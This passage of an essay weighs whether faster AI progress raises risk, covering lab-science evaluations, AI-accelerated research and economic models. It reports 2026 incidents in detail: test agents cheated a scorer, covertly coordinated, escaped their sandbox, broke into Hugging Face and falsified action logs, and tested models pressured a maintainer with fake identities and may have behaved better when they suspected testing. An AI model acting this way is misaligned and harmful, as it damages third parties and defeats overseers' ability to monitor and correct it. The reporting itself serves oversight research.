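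It is unclear how soon this might happen. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw laboratory data, which is often ambiguous or comes from a failed experiment. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes another OpenAI test, in which a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. A model that predicted such results well could spare researchers many useless experiments.

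AI could also spare an attacker some laboratory work. OpenAI's system card also describes a simulation, using harmless organisms, of how much laboratory work the model can do on its own. If machines take over the manual work that nearly everyone in Cambridge failed at, vaccine researchers will work faster, but attackers will lose their largest obstacle. Attackers don't need volunteers, regulatory approval or billions of doses, so saving the same amount of laboratory time removes a larger share of their work than of the defenders'.

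Vaccine makers have a further disadvantage compared with software companies. Mozilla could search Firefox for flaws before any attacker found them, but a vaccine maker usually can't finish a vaccine against an engineered virus before someone releases it, because nobody knows what the virus will be. The head start that Toner calls an adaptation buffer is therefore mainly useful for general preparations, such as DNA screening, stocks of masks and spare factory capacity.

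Advocates of speed can reply that regulators are the main cause of delay and could move faster. In an emergency, regulatory review takes up little of the total time. The review in the table took 18 days. Changing what regulators require, and when, would save more time. They could approve a type of vaccine in advance, so that a version for a new virus needs less testing, or agree on trial plans before an outbreak. Governments could also pay to keep factories ready. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, aims to have a vaccine ready for authorization within 100 days of recognizing a new threat.

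Reaching that target could make an enormous difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outbreak begins with 100 cases and the total doubles every week if nobody slows it. After 100 days there would be about two million cases. At the same rate, everyone on Earth would have caught the disease after about 26 weeks, long before day 342. In reality people would stay at home and the spread would slow, but an early vaccine would still help far more than a late one.

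The reply is therefore right that speed is valuable, but the speed it requires is mostly in defensive use. Advance approval, trial agreements and spare factories don't require a new frontier model. They do carry risks, since shorter trials reveal less about side effects and a bad early experience could make people refuse the next vaccine. They also don't solve the problem of delivery. At the end of 2021, a year after the first authorizations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any COVID-19 vaccine.

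For the next few years, faster frontier progress seems more likely to increase biological danger than reduce it. A better model can correct a novice's mistakes as soon as it is released, while a better vaccine design still has to go through most of the same 342 days. This could change if AI solves diseases that human researchers have not been able to, or if governments shorten the later stages of vaccine development enough for faster design to matter. Governments can start shortening those stages now, with existing models.

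## AI systems that caused harm nobody asked for

Fraud, hacking and weapons work begin with a person who wants to do harm, but AI systems can also take harmful actions that nobody intended. This puts the argument's last premise in doubt, because faster progress would sooner bring systems capable of larger unintended actions. Two tests that went wrong in July 2026 are examples.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

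That month, OpenAI measured how well several of its models could hack. In a test called ExploitGym, tens of thousands of AI agents (copies of a model that can act on a computer by themselves) each had to break into a practice program. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, with no internet connection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents instead left messages for one another on an internal OpenAI system, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

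The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took some private data and obtained credentials for the company's internal messaging. They also copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models and datasets. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports that the agents also got into four accounts on four public services and took about 17,600 hostile actions. Agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, though OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

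OpenAI was slow to learn what its agents were doing.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorized message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| July 5 | OpenAI's security team investigates an outage that agents had caused; tests resume within days |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts them out |
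| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents inside its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects those agents to the attack on Hugging Face |

Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to the police, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The laws against hacking that Andreessen relied on in 2023 deter people who intend to break in, but nobody intended this break-in.

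### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' records for six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use.

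The attack grew out of an attempt to cheat on the test. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets are impossible to break in the required way, and OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were ones none of its models had ever solved. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce correct answers by cheating. But they believed an automatic scorer would check how they had got those answers, so they looked for ways to fool it and thought Hugging Face might hold clues.

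Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 cited getting information about the scorer, or access to it, as a reason. Many also cited finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 cited helping the other agents. An AI model sorted these reasons, and the investigators had little time to check its work.

OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents got their answers. The agents could have passed by submitting what they already had, so their break-in at a company was unnecessary.

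The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one agent vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered the email manipulative. But Wijk and colleagues found that at most six agents considered alerting a human and that none tried. At least 7 percent of the records contained small tests in which an agent falsified the log of its own actions.

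This counts against the view that greater intelligence makes models safer by itself. The agents understood what they were doing. A smarter model would have recognized the problem at least as well, and might have got further.

The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the list of questions in advance, and could redact anything that was not public. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of that model had joined the attack. In comments on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader objected that the team was far too small and its scope too narrow, and another argued that nobody should call such a report independent. The figures for scale are probably sound, because the investigators traced a sample of messages back to their senders and found very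 few missing, but their account of motives is less certain.

### OpenAI's explanation and California's lawsuit

OpenAI attributes the attack partly to how it trained the model. During training, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code, and were rewarded for it. They also learned to work together on tasks where OpenAI wanted cooperation, and carried this over to settings where OpenAI did not want it.

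OpenAI's explanation also covers safeguards it had but did not use. It ran the test without the protections it puts around its public products. In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions made a model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the test. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The people who led the response in July never learned of the warning signs from May.

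The claim about monitors may be somewhat overstated. OpenAI made it in late August, after using lessons from the attack to improve its monitoring, so the monitors it had in early July might have done worse.

On November 16 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI itself reported missed warnings and idle monitors, which support California's case, but it also reported that its agents got through flaws nobody had known about, which supports its defense. The case matters beyond OpenAI because a company that has to pay for its agents' break-ins has a reason to turn its monitors on.

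The incident looks bad for acceleration, but this explanation is more favorable to it. If existing safeguards would have prevented the attack, a company could in principle build stronger models quickly and monitor them properly. However, OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and people who run those models on their own machines may not monitor them at all. OpenAI had removed most of its protections for a test, but many users of open-weight models would normally run them that way.

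### How Hugging Face responded

Advocates of faster progress can point to Hugging Face's use of AI to defend itself. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the company first asked leading commercial models to analyze the attack, but their safety filters blocked the requests. The filters could not distinguish a defender studying malicious code from an attacker writing it. Hugging Face then turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines. The Stack quotes the company as saying that this also kept the attacker's data in-house.

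The episode is strong evidence that restrictions can hurt defenders during an attack. A company that sells a closed model could reduce the problem by approving security teams in advance, so that its filters don't block their requests. But approval takes time, and a small company may not think to apply until it needs help. For such a company, downloading a model is a sensible precaution.

Hugging Face's defense was incomplete. The agents were inside its servers for about two days, over a weekend. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents, including those that coordinated the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, for unknown reasons. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face shut it out the next day, and nobody can say how much further the agents would have got if those had kept running.

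### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

Later that July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem while running a single hacking challenge on several models, with internet access enabled and the usual safeguards against hacking disabled. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes the institute's count of 19 unapproved actions against real people or organizations, which agents took in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

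Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that AI agents tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. Neither of the models involved was on sale in the form the institute tested. The institute says no harm resulted, while Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". A tired volunteer with a long queue of reports is badly placed to resist this kind of pressure.

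The institute then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had behaved this way. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful. As at OpenAI, the model did harm that it could recognize as harm.

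Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. This is the best evidence in either incident that later models can be safer as well as more capable, and it counts against the assumption that danger always rises with capability. But the newer models also said more often that they were being tested. They may have learned not to attack strangers, or they may behave better when they suspect that someone is checking. Researchers can't easily tell which from a replay, and as models get better at recognizing tests, it will be harder to build one that looks like ordinary work.

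Ten runs in 122 is about 8 percent, but that figure comes from a test that invited hacking and removed the safeguards, so it does not indicate how often the model would do this for a customer. Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases and found four. All were in hacking tests in which Claude had been assured that it was in a simulation with no internet access, when a setup mistake had connected it. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million flagged records and found nothing else as severe. Human error played a larger part in those four cases than in the attack on Hugging Face. Less serious misconduct seems to be fairly common. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

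### When AI speeds up AI research

AI progress can also speed itself up. AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and analyze the results, which helps them build the next model. If that model is better at this work, the one after it may arrive even sooner. Progress may then become faster than some advocates of acceleration are comfortable with.

METR's Thomas Kwa notes that faster coding can raise research output only by a limited amount unless the other steps speed up too. If researchers spend half their time writing code and half on other work, such as choosing ideas and waiting for experiments, then even instant coding would let them complete at most twice as many projects.

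METR tried to measure the overall effect at one company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR.

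The estimate is based on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

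According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration in AI progress. METR guesses that help from AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the trend over the next year. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found acceleration on three of four measures and credited reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

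Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The secrecy is understandable, but it means governments and the public have to judge a possible runaway process from a summary.

Anthropic's warning system may also have lagged. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

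Forecasters at the AI Futures Project responded at once to METR's estimate. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI has sped up progress to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. They now forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They define its arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

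These forecasts are much less certain than the measurements. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed, and even the team member who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest gave only even odds of one before 2029. Three months later their timelines moved sharply, mainly because of one estimate with wide error bars and mostly hidden evidence. Their earlier scenario had also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. That error is too small to dismiss the forecast, but it could easily move the date by a year or more.

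The measured speed-up matters for oversight even if the forecasts are wrong. If Anthropic's models improve twice as fast, its safety staff have half as long to study each gain in ability. AI can help them too, but perhaps less than it helps the people who build the models. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where a computer can score the result. When an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in May, the team had no such score to help it judge whether this was a nuisance or a warning.

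### From the incidents to policy

The incidents show that a model's abilities can grow faster than its developer's oversight, even at a rich company that employs safety researchers. But a slowdown wouldn't necessarily fix this. OpenAI left its monitors off, failed to pass on a warning and set tasks that nobody could solve, and it could have made the same mistakes developing models half as fast. About six weeks passed between the first warning signs and the attack. Another six weeks would have helped only if someone had used the time to find out what the agents were doing.

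Haste may have made the mistakes more likely. OpenAI restarted its tests within days of the July outage, before it understood what the agents had been doing. OpenAI does not blame time pressure, and outsiders can't tell whether a slower schedule would have led anyone to ask more questions.

A slowdown tied to specific work is easier to justify. After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training, strengthened the security of its research systems and moved staff to safety work. It also began requiring monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. OpenAI said these measures caused significant costs and delays, which suggests that it could not have taken them all without slowing down. That autumn, several company leaders called for pacing AI development.

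Advocates of faster AI progress reply that people learn to oversee strong models by working with them, and there is a good deal of truth in this. OpenAI improved its monitors by studying a real attack. Wijk and colleagues had over a thousand records, many of them millions of words long, and could not have read them in time without AI. The newer Claude models may have attacked less because Anthropic had learned from older ones.

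But like Hoffman's case for early use, this is a reason to spend time with each model rather than to hurry the next one. Wijk and colleagues also found a weakness in the AI assistance. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading, and in one case it played down plainly deceptive behavior. They saw no sign that it lied to them but are not confident that they would have noticed. If overseers come to depend on models with the same faults the overseers are looking for, stronger models could make oversight look better than it is.

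Newton's objection to Zuckerberg, that some harms allow no second attempt, applies here too, although this attack did allow one. Hugging Face lost some private data and had to replace its credentials, which is minor compared with what ordinary cybercriminals do every week. The people who study these systems full time had not expected even that much damage. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators recalls hearing that agents had left notes for one another and assuming the reports were garbled.

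## Three economic models of speed and risk

Hugging Face recovered from its break-in, but a more capable system might do irreversible harm. Economists have modeled how much of such risk is worth taking for the sake of growth, and whether faster progress raises or lowers it. Three of the best-known models lead to conflicting advice, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about where the danger comes from and whether halting progress is safe.

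### Waiting for bad news

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses. They call that outcome a disaster, and their examples include disinformation and cyberattacks aided by AI. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back.

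Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Let *p* be the probability that one is, and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so. Every quiet year is mildly good news, so *p* falls at a yearly rate of

λ*p*(1 − *p*)

In the paper's example, *p* starts at 20 percent, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive (λ = 0.05). After 20 years without a disaster, *p* falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. A sector that waits therefore takes a smaller risk when it switches.

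Waiting also has a cost, which is the extra output the sector could have had. Let *O* be a sector's yearly output with the old technology and *N* its output with the new one. *O* grows at the rate *a* and *N* at the faster rate *g*. Let *r* be the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future output loses value compared with present output, which must be higher than *g*. Let *q* be the chance that the sector can't switch back, and *d* the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of *N*. In simplified form, the sector should adopt the new technology when

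*N* − *O* > *p*λ*q* × [*O*/(*r* − *a*) + (*d* − 1)*N*/(*r* − *g*)]

The left side is what the sector gains this year. On the right, *p*λ*q* is the chance that a disaster arrives this year and traps the sector. The term in brackets is the loss from being trapped, summed over all future years. Each year's loss is the old output the sector can never return to plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new output.

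As *p* falls and *N* rises relative to *O*, more sectors pass this test, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption should therefore begin slowly and speed up once people are fairly sure no disaster is coming.

A faster-growing technology may justify a longer wait, because damage grows with the technology's abilities. A better text generator can be used to write better disinformation. The table applies the test in year 40 to a sector where damage would be three times output. It sets the old technology's output at 100 and uses the paper's other figures: a discount rate of 4 percent, growth of 2 percent for the old technology, and an even chance of being trapped.

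| | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Output with the new technology | 127 | 205 |
| Gain from using it this year | 27 | 105 |
| Expected loss from using it this year | 19 | 172 |
| Best choice | Adopt | Wait |

The faster technology offers nearly four times the gain of the slower one, but nine times the expected loss. Full adoption across the economy takes about 40 years with the slower technology and almost 60 with the faster one.

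This result depends on the damage being large. If damage is smaller than the sector's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt the technology more quickly, as most people would expect. The result also depends heavily on the discount rate. At 3.8 percent growth and a 4 percent discount rate, a trapped sector's losses have a present value of 500 times the first-year loss. With a 5 percent discount rate and everything else unchanged, the faster technology reaches full adoption first, after about 32 years instead of 36.

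The factor of 500 also depends on the assumptions that damage keeps growing with the technology forever and that nobody finds a defense. Advocates of speed dispute these assumptions. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that faster adoption can be best if regulation or something else prevents misuse.

Acemoglu and Lensman take the technology's rate of improvement as given and ask how quickly people should adopt it. Their model is therefore an argument against faster release, not directly against acceleration. It suggests that unregulated companies would release AI models too early because they bear only part of the damage. A social media company, for example, might profit from AI-written disinformation that harms a democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

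### Learning by using

In this model, people learn about the danger just by waiting, however few sectors use the technology. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) shows that the advice can reverse if people learn from the technology's use instead. Faster adoption then reveals harms sooner, so society can respond sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if adoption can be undone.

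The better assumption depends on the type of misuse. Banks learn about voice fraud from real cases, most of them small, but nobody should want to learn about engineered viruses that way. An open-weight model also cannot be recalled once released.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows both kinds of learning. Its model has a regulator facing a company that may know more about the technology and may care less about its harms. The best protection against the worst case is a cap on how far the company may scale the technology in each period. The regulator raises or holds the cap as evidence arrives. Of the policies that protect equally well against the worst case, this is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. But the right level for the cap depends on how dangerous the regulator believes the technology is, so someone who thinks AI is mostly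 safe could accept the argument and set a very high limit.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator decide for each product whether to allow immediate release or require a limited trial, then use any trial results to approve or withdraw the product. This suits a closed model better than one with published weights, unless the trial comes before publication.

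### When standing still is dangerous

All of these proposals assume that it is safe to wait with the old technology. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out that the world already has nuclear weapons and the means to engineer pathogens. If the chance of existential catastrophe (human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss) stayed at 0.1 percent a year, the chance of one within 1,000 years would be 63 percent, and under permanent stagnation one would be practically certain eventually.

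Let *A* be the level of technology, *h*(*A*) the yearly risk of catastrophe at that level, and *s*(*A*) the speed at which technology is advancing when it gets there. Total risk *X* is the sum over all the levels that civilization passes through:

*X* = ∫ *h*(*A*)/*s*(*A*) d*A*

The chance of surviving forever is e^(−*X*). Speed is in the denominator because a civilization that advances faster spends less time at each level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous stretch of technology takes 50 years to cross, at a risk of 1 percent a year. That adds 0.5 to *X*, and civilization has a 61 percent chance of surviving the stretch. At twice the speed, the stretch adds 0.25, and the chance rises to 78 percent.

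If more advanced technology never becomes safe enough, *X* is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed. So in this simple version, faster progress either improves the odds or makes no difference, even if the next few decades are more dangerous than the present.

The simple version gives no reason to expect that later technology will be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find one in wealth. They let society give up some consumption for safety, for example by banning risky products or paying for disease monitoring. Let *x* be the share of possible consumption that people keep. In the paper's numerical example,

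*h* = *k* × *A* × *x*²

where *k* is a constant. If people keep everything (*x* = 1), doubling the level of technology doubles the yearly risk. But if they hold consumption steady and put the whole gain into safety, *x* halves, and so does the risk.

Richer people have more reason to make this choice, because extra consumption means less to them and they have more to lose. In the example, the best policy for a poor society is to spend nothing on safety and let the risk rise. Later the best policy becomes strict and the risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. Faster growth brings the strict period sooner.

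The paper estimates the effect of technology jumping ahead by ten years today. Assuming a current risk of 0.1 percent a year and a 65 percent chance of long-term survival, the jump raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. That is a large gain when the survival of civilization is at stake, but a 1.1 percent chance that the acceleration itself causes a catastrophe would cancel it.

### How speed can still raise the risk

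Some danger may come from the act of advancing, as when a laboratory trains a model whose behavior nobody can predict. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk. In their model, yearly risk is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ but halves the time needed to make the same advances, so the total risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1). If ζ = 1, each new technology carries the same risk however quickly it follows the last, so speed doesn't affect the total. Doubling the speed raises the total by about 41 percent if ζ = 1.5 and lowers it by about 29 percent if ζ = 0.5.

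Nobody has measured ζ for AI. Events like OpenAI's rapid restart of its tests after the July outage would raise it above 1, since a team with less time between experiments learns less from each. Safety policy can offset some of this if one measure covers many experiments. For example, monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against outbreaks from any laboratory, while safety equipment has to be bought for each one.

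Uneven progress is a second problem. The model assumes that everything relevant to risk speeds up together, including vaccines and safety rules. In one example from the paper, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates. The acceleration turns a finite total risk into an infinite one, so survival goes from possible to impossible. Much of the defense against misuse, including vaccine trials and the spread of signed recordings, looks more like this example than the case where everything speeds up together.

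The wealth effect also depends on a government buying enough safety. In a 2019 online discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that countries, however rich, may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. This good objection applies to AI in particular, since the people who want to outrun China often also want to accelerate AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could overturn their result.

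They also write that if Andreessen's writings are taken to mean that society should never give up much consumption for safety, their paper doesn't support that view, because growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing severe regulation sooner.

The newest version of the paper, from December 2025, is a little more qualified. Trammell and Aschenbrenner now conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". In passages quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, they add that this rate can be finite if risk rises steeply with the pace of experiments. The paper doesn't estimate how the current speed of AI progress compares with this rate, so progress could already be too fast even if the safest rate is above zero. The newsletter nevertheless takes the paper as proof that danger is something to outrun.

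### Weighing growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) again assumes that society is safe if it stops. In the model, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, but each year of using it brings a small chance that everyone dies. Jones has in mind the danger of AI escaping human purposes, not of criminals using it.

Let *g* be the growth rate, *h* the yearly chance of extinction, and *v* the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans' choices about risk imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to them. Average consumption is around $40,000, so *v* is about 6 today. Society should keep using the AI as long as

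*h* × *v* ≤ *g*

The left side is the expected loss of life from one more year of AI, and the right side is the gain in consumption from that year. With *g* at 10 percent and *h* at 1 percent, society should stop when *v* reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with γ, the curvature of utility. With γ = 1, doubling consumption adds the same amount of well-being whether people start poor or rich. With γ above 1, well-being from consumption has an upper limit.

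Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's. With γ = 1, *v* = 6 + ln *c*. For *v* to reach 10, ln *c* must be 4, so consumption must grow about 55-fold. At 10 percent a year that takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent. With γ = 2, *v* = 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent higher than today.

| γ | Consumption when society stops, compared with today | Years of AI use | Chance of extinction |
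|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

So a modest change in an assumption about human wants changes the answer from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to stopping after a brief experiment. The answer is just as sensitive to the risk. If *h* is 2 percent instead of 1, society should stop when *v* reaches 5, and since *v* is already 6, society should never start.

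Jones's second model adds health. The risk now comes all at once, when society adopts the AI, and the model gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting. Let *m* be the yearly death rate and *n* the discount rate adjusted for births, which Jones sets at 1 percent. With γ = 2, total welfare is proportional to

7/(*n* + *m*) − 1/(*n* + *m* + *g*)

Without AI, growth is 2 percent and the death rate is 1 percent, so welfare is 350 − 25 = 325. With AI and 10 percent growth, welfare is 350 − 8.3, or about 342. The largest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/342, or about 5 percent. Infinite consumption would raise welfare only to 350, which would raise the largest acceptable risk to about 7 percent.

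Longer lives increase the first term instead. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average, welfare rises to 458 and the acceptable risk to 29 percent. Advocates who promise cures therefore have a much better argument than those who promise wealth. Giving more weight to future generations widens the difference. In one of Jones's examples with infinite consumption, the added weight lowers the acceptable risk to 3 percent if AI only makes people richer but raises it to 91 percent if AI also halves the death rate.

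Many people will find 29 percent far too high, let alone 91. In the model, a 10 percent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and Jones acknowledges that many people disagree with this.

Jones compares using AI now with never using it, but the dispute over speed is mostly about whether to use it sooner or later. His second model can also be applied to that question. In the case most favorable to AI, with γ = 2 and a halved death rate, if the chance of extinction is 5 percent when society starts today, waiting a year would be worthwhile if it lowered that chance to below about 4.4 percent. So the assumptions that justify a 29 percent risk over giving up AI forever also justify a year's delay for a fairly small gain in safety. The blog post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds the option of a pause to the model.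 After its author corrected a coding error in August 2025, it found that some pause was best under certain assumptions.

Society can also spend money on safety directly. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. In most of the cases he considers, this justifies spending at least 1 percent of national income a year on reducing the risk from AI, even without counting the benefits to future generations.

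### Why the advice differs

| | Acemoglu and Lensman | Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of risk | Harmful uses that some sectors can't escape | Existential catastrophe from any technology | Extinction caused by advanced AI |
| Is standing still safe? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can society learn about the risk? | Yes, by waiting | No, it already knows the risk | No, it already knows the risk |
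| Advice | Adopt gradually, and more slowly if damage is large and growth is fast | Usually speed up technology in general, and regulate more strictly as wealth grows | Accept little risk for wealth alone, but much more for longer lives |

The three models could all be right about the worlds they describe. A high γ supports caution in Jones's model, because more wealth is hardly worth risking death for. It supports growth in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, because people will pay for safety as they become wealthy, and long-term survival there is possible only if γ is above 1.

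None of the three models estimates whether AI now helps attackers or defenders more. Each combines both sides into a single risk, whereas Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws counts each side's discoveries separately. The inputs are also rough. Jones describes his yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent as "completely made up", and Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20 percent by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts. The models can help identify which facts would change the advice, but a hospital or bank can't use them to determine whether the next frontier model will make it safer.

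Of the three models, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's gives the most support to advocates of acceleration, but it covers technology as a whole over centuries. Someone could accept all of it and still want to slow frontier AI for a few years while vaccines, DNA screening and software repair catch up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that holding back particular dangerous technologies may lower risk more than changing the speed of all technology.

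### What extra time is worth

Slowing down helps most if people use the time to make AI safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among serving customers, building stronger models and doing safety research. A regulator wants to cap the monthly risk that humans lose control of AI, but can't let development fall more than 12 months behind, because a rival might catch up.

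In Gan's scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The final model's risk would be about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. That takes at least 17 of the 30 months available, even if the company devotes all its computing power to it. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the risk cap and the 30-month deadline.

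It is probably best to do much of the safety research first. Computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, so a company that starts a year late can follow its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Under one such plan, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service.

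Those figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and a reader who thinks 75 percent is far too high can discount the 8 percent too. The dependence on research productivity is harder to dismiss, because a delay without useful safety work would keep a dangerous model in use for longer. As Gan notes, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk.

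## Speeding up only the technologies that protect

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model mostly treats technology as one thing that moves at one speed. But a government that funds vaccines and bans nerve gas already favors some technologies over others, and several writers think it should do this much more deliberately. These writers would speed up technologies that protect people and slow down, or at least not speed up, those that endanger them.

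### The order in which technologies arrive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this idea in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He argued that nobody can reliably stop a technology with large commercial value, at least if making it takes no rare materials or big factories. An imperfect ban on ozone-destroying chemicals is good enough, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating weapons could be final. People can still change how fast each technology arrives, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom called for "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. In biology, he wanted vaccines, protective gear and diagnostics to come before weapons.

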